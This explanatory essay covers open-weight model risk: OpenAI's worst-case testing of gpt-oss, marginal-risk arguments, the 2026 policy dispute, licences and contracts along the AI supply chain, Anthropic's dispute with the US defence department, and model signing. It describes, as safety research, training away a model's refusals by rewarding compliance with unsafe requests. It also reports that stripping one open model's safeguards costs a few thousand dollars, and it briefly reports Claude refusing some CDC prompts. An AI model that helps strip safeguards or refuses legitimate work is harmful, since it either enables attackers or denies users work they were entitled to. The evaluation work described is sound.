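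OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added to the model's skills, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

To estimate the worst case, a developer first has to decide which attacker it is worried about, because the attacker's skills, data and budget determine how much they can alter the model. The developer then acts as that attacker by removing the model's refusals, training it further in the dangerous subject, and giving it tools such as a web browser. Finally, it compares the altered model with a fixed danger threshold, with human experts, and with the models that attackers can already use.

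### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed this approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In the company's risk framework, High capability in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating one of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

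*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good data and a computing budget that could run to millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. When they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, its refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability.

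For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted o3, which the company had judged to be below High. The cybersecurity comparison used only o3. The main results were:

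| Tests | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Usually ahead, often by little |
| Biology tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Neither model succeeded without hints | Not compared |

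OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, and the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so their comparison is cautious and probably overstates how much gpt-oss added beyond them. Their estimate of gpt-oss's absolute capability is less cautious, because they had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. Many of the model's failures in cybersecurity were also general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and better software around the model might correct some of these without changing the weights. The worst case for a published model can therefore get worse after release, so a developer needs a wide safety margin when it sets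 its limit. Partnership on AI reports a related suggestion from its 2024 workshop, that open models should meet a higher bar than proprietary ones.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Roughly:

marginal risk = worst case with the new model − worst case with the models already available

One argument for releasing a model is that withholding it protects nobody if criminals can download an equally capable one, and could deprive honest users of a good model. OpenAI gave the comparison with available models more weight for gpt-oss than it had for earlier releases, because it would have so little ability to intervene after release.

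The objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. Suppose experts agree that a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 50. Five developers then release models one after another, each scoring two points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal increase of two points, which may be smaller than the test's margin of error, yet the fifth model scores 60. OpenAI's researchers raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A developer can also compare its model with the best open-weight model available on a fixed earlier date. If that date came just before the first of these five releases, the fifth developer would report an increase of ten points.

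The choice of baseline creates another difficulty. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one of the company's biology tests. Knowing that a new model only matches its competitors is less reassuring when they are already nearly as good as experts. A hosted model such as o3 is also an imperfect baseline, because its provider can close an attacker's account. Two models with equal scores may also differ in running cost or in how easily people can fine-tune them, and the formula misses these differences unless the developer tests for them.

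The public baseline has moved quickly since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A marginal-risk comparison can therefore go out of date while a developer is still preparing its release.

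### Testing since gpt-oss

Few developers appear to have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues were still urging developers to treat such tests as necessary. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cybersecurity tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench. These scores are more informative than refusal rates, but a score for the model as released does not show how much more capable an attacker could make it.

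Governments have evaluated some models after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's weights were released. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its safeguards and security were mixed. Its hacking ability resembled that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The evaluation helps companies decide whether to use the model and gives the next developer a baseline, but it came too late to affect the release of GLM-5.2.

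### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the leading American models, and reports followed that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face signed it, among others, as did Google and OpenAI according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he said he had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

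The two sides agree that nobody can take back published weights. In their letter, the companies concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions". Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that open models should not escape duties to reduce risk, though it calls a ban a terrible idea. Here Amodei has the better argument, because the companies ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and by the time serious harm from an open-weight model has been demonstrated, its developer can no longer withdraw it.

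On security, the companies argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the subject. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so defenders have reason to want the same tools, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. A developer should therefore not use the benefits of openness in cybersecurity to justify releasing dangerous biological capabilities.

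The letter is more convincing about concentration of power. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and locks customers in to their suppliers. The June directive, for example, was a single government letter that led to every customer losing two models. Critics also suspect self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among those who warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. But the letter's signatories have interests too. One of them, Nvidia, sells the chips on which people run open models.

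Open weights can create a different kind of dependence, according to a November 2026 report by the chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Companies can rename a model and build it into other products, which makes it harder to find than network equipment. Some new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairs do not oppose open weights in general. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

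Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using these models would not stop misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The argument is right about misuse but does not address the chairs' worry about dependence.

The hardest of these questions is whether restraint by one developer achieves anything. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. An essay in Lawfare likewise calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the June directive. In September, according to the House report, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld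 from the public five months earlier. The chairs add that removing the Z.ai model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

These events suggest that restraint by a leading developer delays wide access to a model's capabilities by months. That delay can be very useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. Restraint is much less useful when the developer's model only matches one that anyone can already download.

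Governments cannot easily restrict a model after it is published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments can control access to a hosted model because its provider can refuse users. An analysis in Tech Policy Press explains that open-weight models have so far avoided export licensing because nobody can practically contain their distribution once they are public. Amodei would act earlier, by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation. He also accepts that mandatory testing would have to include China to be effective. Until such testing exists, each developer has to set most of its own limits.

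### Deciding how far to go

A developer can start with internal use and move one step at a time, stopping where the evidence runs out:

1. **From internal use to selected customers.** The developer has tested the model with its refusals removed and knows which dangerous tasks it can do. It can see how each customer uses the model and can cut any of them off.
2. **From selected customers to general hosted access.** Outside testers have tried to defeat the safeguards and could not reliably obtain seriously harmful help. Monitoring has caught the misuse that occurred during the restricted period. One jailbreak need not prevent this step if the developer can fix it quickly.
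3. **From general hosted access to a staged release.** After worst-case fine-tuning with good tools and a realistic budget, the model remains below a fixed danger threshold by more than the margin of error. A small marginal risk is not enough on its own.
4. **From the last stage to open weights.** Independent testers who were free to alter the weights have reached the same result. The developer has compared the model with today's open models and with those of a fixed earlier date, and it would still publish if it knew that copies without safeguards would circulate permanently.

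If new evidence contradicts an earlier result, the developer should move back a step, which it can do at any point before publishing the weights.

Suppose the developer in the hiring example uses the test with a danger threshold of 60 and a margin of error of four points. If its 70-billion-weight model scores 50 after worst-case fine-tuning, the developer can begin a staged release. If the model scores 58, the developer should keep it hosted, even if the best open-weight model already scores 57. The developer could instead publish a less capable version, or retrain the model without the dangerous material and test it again.

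The decision is harder if the model scores 62 and somebody else has already published one that scores 65. Withholding the weaker model would then protect few people. But the weaker model might be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune, and it would give criminals an alternative if model hubs removed the stronger one. The developer should offer only hosted access unless tests show that the model is neither cheaper to run nor easier to fine-tune, and defenders need something that only the weights can provide.

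## Contracts and licences between developers, intermediaries and deployers

Customers of a hosted model accept a contract when they open an account. Open weights come with a licence, a standing permission to use and copy them on certain conditions. Either may include an acceptable use policy, which is the provider's list of prohibited uses. These documents matter because most of the duties assigned in the hiring example bind the companies only once they agree to them.

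### What each contract should settle

The contract between the software firm and the retailer is the easiest to get right, because the two companies know each other and can negotiate. The time limits in this table are only suggestions:

| Term | What to settle | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The purpose, the forbidden uses, and who decides doubtful cases | The tool ranks applicants for shop jobs; any other use needs the firm's written consent |
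| Modification | What the customer may change and must then retest | The retailer may move the shortlist cut-off within the range the firm has tested, but may not switch off the age filter |
| Technical access | What the supplier can see or change after delivery, and what the customer can test | The retailer may run its own tests on matched CVs |
| Security | Who protects the weights, the data and the accounts | The firm secures the server, and the retailer secures its recruiters' logins |
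| Logging and audit | What each party records, for how long, and who may inspect it | The firm records which model version produced each ranking |
| Notice | Deadlines for reporting incidents and announcing model changes | 24 hours for a data leak, 30 days for a new model |
| Suspension | What allows the supplier to cut off access, and how the customer carries on | The retailer keeps a manual procedure for sorting applications |
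| Indemnity | Which losses one party repays to the other, and up to what limit | The retailer repays the firm's costs if its staff break the rules on use |
| Flow-down | Which terms the customer must impose on its own customers | The retailer's franchisees accept the same bans |

Terms on permitted uses need the most careful drafting. Recruiters would know what not to ask a tool if its terms banned inferring applicants' health, but not if they banned "harmful" hiring practices. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites an argument that use restrictions are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and there is strong agreement that the conduct is wrong. It also cites a proposal to tailor restrictions to particular high-risk fields, such as healthcare.

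A supplier also needs a milder response to misuse than ending the contract. The template in *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists suspension events separately from termination events. If the software firm could only terminate, it would have to choose between ignoring one recruiter's misuse and taking the tool away from every shop. With a right to suspend, it can block that recruiter's account the same day and give the retailer two weeks to respond.

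An indemnity pays only up to any limit the contract sets on it. Suppose the software firm pays a model provider €60,000 a year, and the contract limits the provider's liability, including under the indemnity, to one year's fees. If a fault in the model costs the firm €1.5 million in refunds and repairs, the firm can recover only €60,000, or 4% of its loss. The firm should therefore check the limit before relying on the indemnity.

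### How a prohibition travels down the chain

Suppose the developer's licence forbids using the model to infer a job applicant's health. The licence also contains a flow-down clause, which requires each customer to impose the same terms on its own customers. The ban has to pass through several companies before it reaches the retailer's recruiters.

The volunteer has to publish the licence along with the 4-bit copy. If the volunteer leaves it out, or labels the copy with a more permissive licence, the software firm will not see the ban on the page it downloads from. The firm could find the ban in a few minutes by reading the licence on the developer's own page.

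The firm then has to write the ban into its contract with the retailer. If it uses a standard contract that forbids only unlawful use, the contract bans only what discrimination and privacy law already prohibit. Finally, somebody has to put the ban into the recruiters' instructions, because the retailer's legal department signs the contract but its recruiters operate the tool.

The ban can also fail even when everyone copies it faithfully. The CV tool might use the model only to summarise applications and then send the summaries to another supplier's scoring program. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that use restrictions may not carry over to software that receives a model's output. A ban on what people do with "the model" could therefore not cover a scoring program that treats a gap in employment as a sign of illness. The developer can avoid this by extending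 the ban to the model's outputs.

Even if the retailer's contract includes the ban, the developer usually cannot enforce it against the retailer, because that contract is with the software firm and a contract generally gives rights only to its parties. The developer has to rely on the firm to act, unless the contract expressly gives the developer rights. A good flow-down clause therefore requires the firm to repeat the ban in the retailer's contract, enforce it and report breaches.

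If the firm rents the model from a cloud host, the terms pass through signed contracts, so they are less likely to get lost. But Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the firm may have no contract with the model's developer, only with the host.

### Hosted terms and open licences compared

The effect of a use restriction depends on what the provider can see and do. Anthropic's terms for its model Claude illustrate this, because the company has supplied the model under two quite different arrangements. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute discussed below, describes both.

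Commercial customers agree not to use Claude for listed applications. Anthropic also runs safeguards that detect some harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The US defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov's usage policy, which a court called a "purely contractual limit", had fewer restrictions. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

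Open-weight licences differ mainly in whether they restrict use. The MIT licence, which Microsoft chose for VibeVoice and Z.ai for GLM-5.3, lets anyone use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. OpenRAIL licences, designed for AI models, list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes on the model to include that list.

| | Claude, commercial | Claude Gov | OpenRAIL licence | MIT licence |
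|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Listed applications | Fewer, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Listed harmful uses | None |
| Who accepts the terms | The customer | The partners whose platforms the department uses | Whoever takes a copy | Whoever takes a copy |
| What the developer sees | Some harmful activity, as it happens | Nothing directly | Nothing | Nothing |
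| What backs up the limits | Technical safeguards and the contract | The contract | The licence | Not applicable |

For enforcement, Claude Gov has more in common with an OpenRAIL model than with the commercial Claude, because Anthropic cannot see the requests.

Use restrictions make an open licence harder to combine with other software. They conflict with the GPL, a common software licence that forbids anyone who passes on the software from adding restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) acknowledges that use restrictions also contradict the freedoms that the open-source movement stands for. A developer that adds them should check whether its model still qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. Vague restrictions are also hard to enforce. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) gives the example of JSON, a popular data format, whose licence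 grants the usual permissions but forbids using the software for evil, a term no court could apply with confidence.

### Whether a licence binds a downloader

A use restriction in an open licence normally relies on copyright. The developer permits copying, which copyright would otherwise forbid, on condition that people respect the restriction. Anyone who breaks the condition loses the permission and infringes the copyright. But copyright may not protect model weights, because they are numbers calculated by a training program. If it doesn't, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy them, and the condition has no force.

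*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that open models lack an enforceable copyright, so their developers cannot make use conditional on the terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* calls the question unclear.

The developer could argue instead that the downloader agreed to a contract. This is easier to show if the hub makes people accept the terms before downloading, and much harder if the person took the volunteer's copy and never saw the terms. *The Mirage* predicts that any such case would be long and contested. A developer that won might still recover little, because it gave the model away and would struggle to prove a financial loss. A court order to stop would be more useful, but nobody can serve one on an anonymous downloader.

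Removing a model's refusals and publishing the result does not always breach the model's licence. The MIT licence, for example, allows people to modify software and publish the modified version.

*The Mirage* warns that restrictions can also discourage researchers from testing a model in good faith, while doing nothing to stop criminals. A developer can reduce the effect on researchers by expressly permitting safety research.

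*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* predicts that private businesses, by contrast, will comply because breaking the terms carries a legal risk, even if the developer might lose in court. The software firm has customers and perhaps investors who will ask whether it has the right to use the model. A use restriction is therefore worth including in an open licence, as long as the developer's risk assessment assumes that some people will ignore it.

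### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. This rule will apply to the CV tool from December 2027. A three-year contract signed today will still be running then, so the parties should include these terms now.

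In Schnurr's reading, the parties can choose how to cooperate but cannot waive the duty. The supplier can decline requests unrelated to a specific obligation of the provider. The software firm could ask the developer how the model's accuracy varies between age groups, because a high-risk system must meet accuracy requirements, but it could not demand all the training data just in case. Schnurr suggests that the more an input affects the system's risks, the more the provider should be able to ask about it.

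Trade secrets do not have to prevent a supplier from sharing information. The supplier can publish general information, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and let a trusted third party check the most sensitive material. Schnurr also considers sending that material to a regulator instead, but Article 25(4) makes the supplier answerable to the system's provider, so this option would first need official guidance.

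The article exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. A programmer who publishes a free library for extracting text from CVs does not have to sign an agreement with every company that uses it. But the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, so the requirement still applies to the developer of an open-weight one.

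The European Commission's published text of the article does not explain this exclusion. A likely reason is that the model influences the finished tool far more than a text extractor does, and the software firm cannot find out by itself how the developer trained the model. The exclusion also limits the effect of another exemption in the Act, which frees providers of most open-source models from supplying documentation. Without the exclusion, a company building a high-risk system on such a model might have no right to any information about the model.

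The rule is still awkward to apply to open-weight models. A developer cannot negotiate separately with everyone who downloads its model, and the MIT licence contains no promise of help. The developer could instead publish a standard agreement that any company building a high-risk system could accept, with documentation, test results and a contact address.

In the example, the software firm has no agreement with the developer or the volunteer. Schnurr observes that a provider cannot make an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify, or with one that does not know anyone is using its product. Schnurr would instead let the duty follow existing contracts, so that a firm renting a model would ask the cloud host for information and the host would ask the developer. This is much more practical than a separate agreement with every company in the chain. But Article 25(4) mentions only the provider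 of the high-risk system and its suppliers, and gives the host no claim against the developer. The host therefore needs a matching promise from the developer for everything it promises the firm.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. That would sensibly exempt a web search service that an AI agent consults. But it would also exempt most developers of open-weight models, since they rarely have such contracts. Excluding general-purpose models from the open-source exception would then achieve very little. The Commission should clarify this before the rules apply.

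### Ruling out high-risk use or the EU market

Article 25(2) allows an opt-out from the duty to cooperate, but Article 25(4) has no equivalent. Schnurr argues that suppliers should still be able to rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they had a contract for a high-risk system and either marketed their product for that purpose or knowingly accepted it. This limit is sensible because a model provider could otherwise forbid use in recruitment in its standard terms while its sales staff signed up recruitment companies.

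If the software firm builds its CV tool on a model with such a clause, it breaches the contract from the first day. The provider could cut off access, and the firm would have a weak claim to help with compliance. A firm that finds such a clause should get a written exception or choose another model.

A clause that excludes the EU market can instead make the firm the model's provider, as explained earlier. The developer might also add the exclusion to a later version, so installing an ordinary update could change the firm's legal position. A firm with a signed contract should therefore ask the developer to promise that the firm may supply the model in the EU, and to give notice before that changes. A firm using a model under a public licence has to reread the terms at every update.

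### The state of the model terms

Under the AI Act, the AI Office may develop voluntary model terms for agreements under Article 25(4) and must publish any such terms free of charge. In June 2026 Schnurr still described these terms only as a possibility, and the July amendments did not require the office to produce them. The provision on model terms lists tools, services, components and processes but not models, although the duty itself does mention models. Templates that left models out would be of little use to the software firm.

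European Commission guidelines on the AI Act may provide more general help. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned guidelines covering responsibilities along the value chain.

The model terms are separate from a set of clauses for public bodies that buy AI, though people sometimes confuse the two. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes these clauses as non-binding templates, updated in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and another for the rest. The high-risk version, the European Commission's *Model Clauses for High-Risk AI* (2025), is a working document and does not represent the Commission's official position. A software firm could borrow from it, but would have to adapt the clauses to its own dealings with a model developer,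 because they were written for a public authority and its supplier.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

Unlike most customers, the US defence department was powerful enough to reject a large provider's terms.

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and permit "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. According to the California ruling, Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

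On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours.

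Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, but found the wider penalties unlawful.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the department in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law. In the majority's view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

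The two courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over the model. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to resolve the problem. The two courts' findings are compatible, because trained refusals work without any action by the developer, whereas a usage policy cannot block a request by itself. A contract should therefore describe the model's built-in refusals separately from the forbidden uses, and state whether the supplier can change or disable the model after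 delivery.

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. Fortune reported that the government was expected to fight the California ruling too. Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described plans to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

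The department's supporters are reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation already under way overseas. A customer in that position needs to know in advance which uses are allowed, and may prefer a supplier with fewer limits.

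But while this justifies changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, it does not by itself justify barring defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the department's demands. If the ruling stands, other providers will have a strong financial reason to give up such limits when a government objects.

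### What contracts can still do

Anthropic's restrictions allowed it to refuse uses it considered unsafe, but they could not stop the department from turning to another supplier. Most use restrictions have the same limitation, because they govern only what one company supplies and a determined customer may find the same capability elsewhere.

Even so, a contract gives a provider grounds to act without going to court. If the software firm's contract bans inferring applicants' health, the firm can, as soon as it has evidence, suspend a recruiter who does so. Without the ban, the firm might be in breach for withholding a service that the retailer had paid for. Suspension works only for hosted services, and only if the provider notices the misuse, but the provider does not have to prove a financial loss or show that copyright protects the weights.

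Contracts also determine which company bears the costs of a failure. The retailer can agree to pay for an investigation if its recruiters broke the rules, and the firm can agree to pay if it changed the model without notice. These terms give each company a reason to take care, if it can afford to pay. The terms do not settle what either company owes a rejected applicant, who has signed neither contract.

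The software firm can use the volunteer's copy of the model for free, but nobody has promised to report faults, announce changes or answer questions about it. A cloud host may charge for the same model and promise all three. Those promises are probably worth paying for when a tool will come under the high-risk rules in 2027.

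## Checking that a copy is the model that was released

A supplier's promises do not show that the file on the software firm's server is the one the developer published. The file may have passed through a hub, a volunteer's computer and the firm's own storage, and someone could have changed it at any point. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a model's files so that a recipient can check who released them and whether they have changed. It works well for a developer's original weights but much less well for the compressed copies that most people run on their own machines.

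### How signing works

A developer could simply publish a hash of each file beside the download. But someone who broke into the page could replace both the file and its hash. A signature prevents this because making one requires a private key, which the developer keeps secret, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the process:

1. **Hash every file.** The developer's signing tool computes a hash of each file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It can divide very large files into portions and hash several at once.
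2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** Each entry gives a file's path and its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. A single list for the whole release makes it harder to combine the weights of one version with the settings of another.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The tool uses the private key to compute a signature that is valid only for this exact list.
4. **Publish the signature.** The developer puts it in a separate file beside the model, so the model's own format does not have to change.
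5. **Verify before loading.** The recipient's tool checks that the signature comes from the expected signer, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a release consists of 30 files, and someone edits only the settings file. The weights still match the manifest, but the settings file does not, so verification fails. A recipient who needs only some of the files can check those alone.

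CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. The recipient should verify the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check would catch a change made on the recipient's disk.

### The OpenSSF specification and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for these signatures in June 2025. The signature file holds the manifest, optional notes and a signature covering the whole manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The format works with any type of model. The signer can use a company certificate, an ordinary pair of keys, or Sigstore, an open-source signing system.

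Sigstore deals with the risk that somebody steals a long-lived private key and signs malicious files with it. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links this identity to the signature. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, and the developer publishes proof of the log entry with the model. Anyone can verify the model years later, even though the certificate has expired. The log also records the signature if a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, so the company can discover it if somebody there checks the log.

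The recipient has to specify who should have signed the model. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, tells users to check for a particular IBM email address and login service. Without that check, an impostor's signature would pass, because it is valid for the impostor's own identity.

Few publishers are known to sign their models. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. IBM still calls its signatures experimental. Kaggle, Google's hub, has tried out a system that signs each model automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). That signature shows which account uploaded the model, which may not belong to whoever trained it. The signing software is also new. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version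 that April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is still labelled "alpha".

If a developer does not sign its weights, the software firm can compare the hashes of its copy with any that the developer has published. It should get the published hashes from somewhere other than the download page, such as the developer's own website.

### What a bill of materials adds

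A signed manifest lists the files in a release, while a bill of materials lists what went into making them, such as training datasets, the original model and the model's software dependencies. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the signing project's discussion page, ralphbean distinguishes both from a provenance record, which describes how the model was built.

For the software firm's fine-tuned model, the bill would name the developer's weights, the volunteer's 4-bit copy, the set of old CVs and the training software, preferably with a hash for each. If the developer later announced a fault in its weights, the firm could search its bills to find every affected product. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific programming, suggested using such records to find all the models trained on a poisoned dataset.

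A publisher can leave things out of a bill of materials or make them up. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for these bills, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A signature shows who vouched for the bill, though not that it is true. CoSAI suggests that recipients stop trusting a signer whose claims turn out to be false. The firm could also use a signed bill as evidence in a contract dispute.

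### The time it takes to hash a large model

Hashing requires reading every byte, so it takes longer for larger models. Published estimates differ a good deal. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates several minutes for a typical 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor. But an older table from Sigstore lists 1.8 seconds for verifying a 14-gigabyte model. At that speed, the 140 gigabytes of weights in the example would take about 18 seconds. Part of the difference probably comes from whether the software hashes many portions of the file at once and whether the file is already in memory.

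Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, can do thousands of calculations at once, but ordinary hashing cannot take advantage of this because each step needs the result of the one before. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) instead uses a Merkle tree. Its software splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes all the blocks in parallel. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. A change to any block changes the final hash.

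The largest model tested had 1.6 billion weights. An ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it, and the GPU was up to 269 times faster. The 269-fold speedup was for SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. For the more common SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the GPU was at most about 52 times faster.

With a Merkle tree, updating the hash after a small change also takes little computation. The example's weights would fill about 17 million blocks, but if one block changed, the software would only have to recompute about 25 hashes. The signer and the recipient have to use the same method, because a tree gives a different result from hashing the file in one pass.

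Hashing on the GPU also improves security. Normally the main processor checks the file and then sends it to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to the machine's memory could alter the weights after the check and before the model runs. Checking the weights on the GPU, where they will be used, leaves less opportunity for this.

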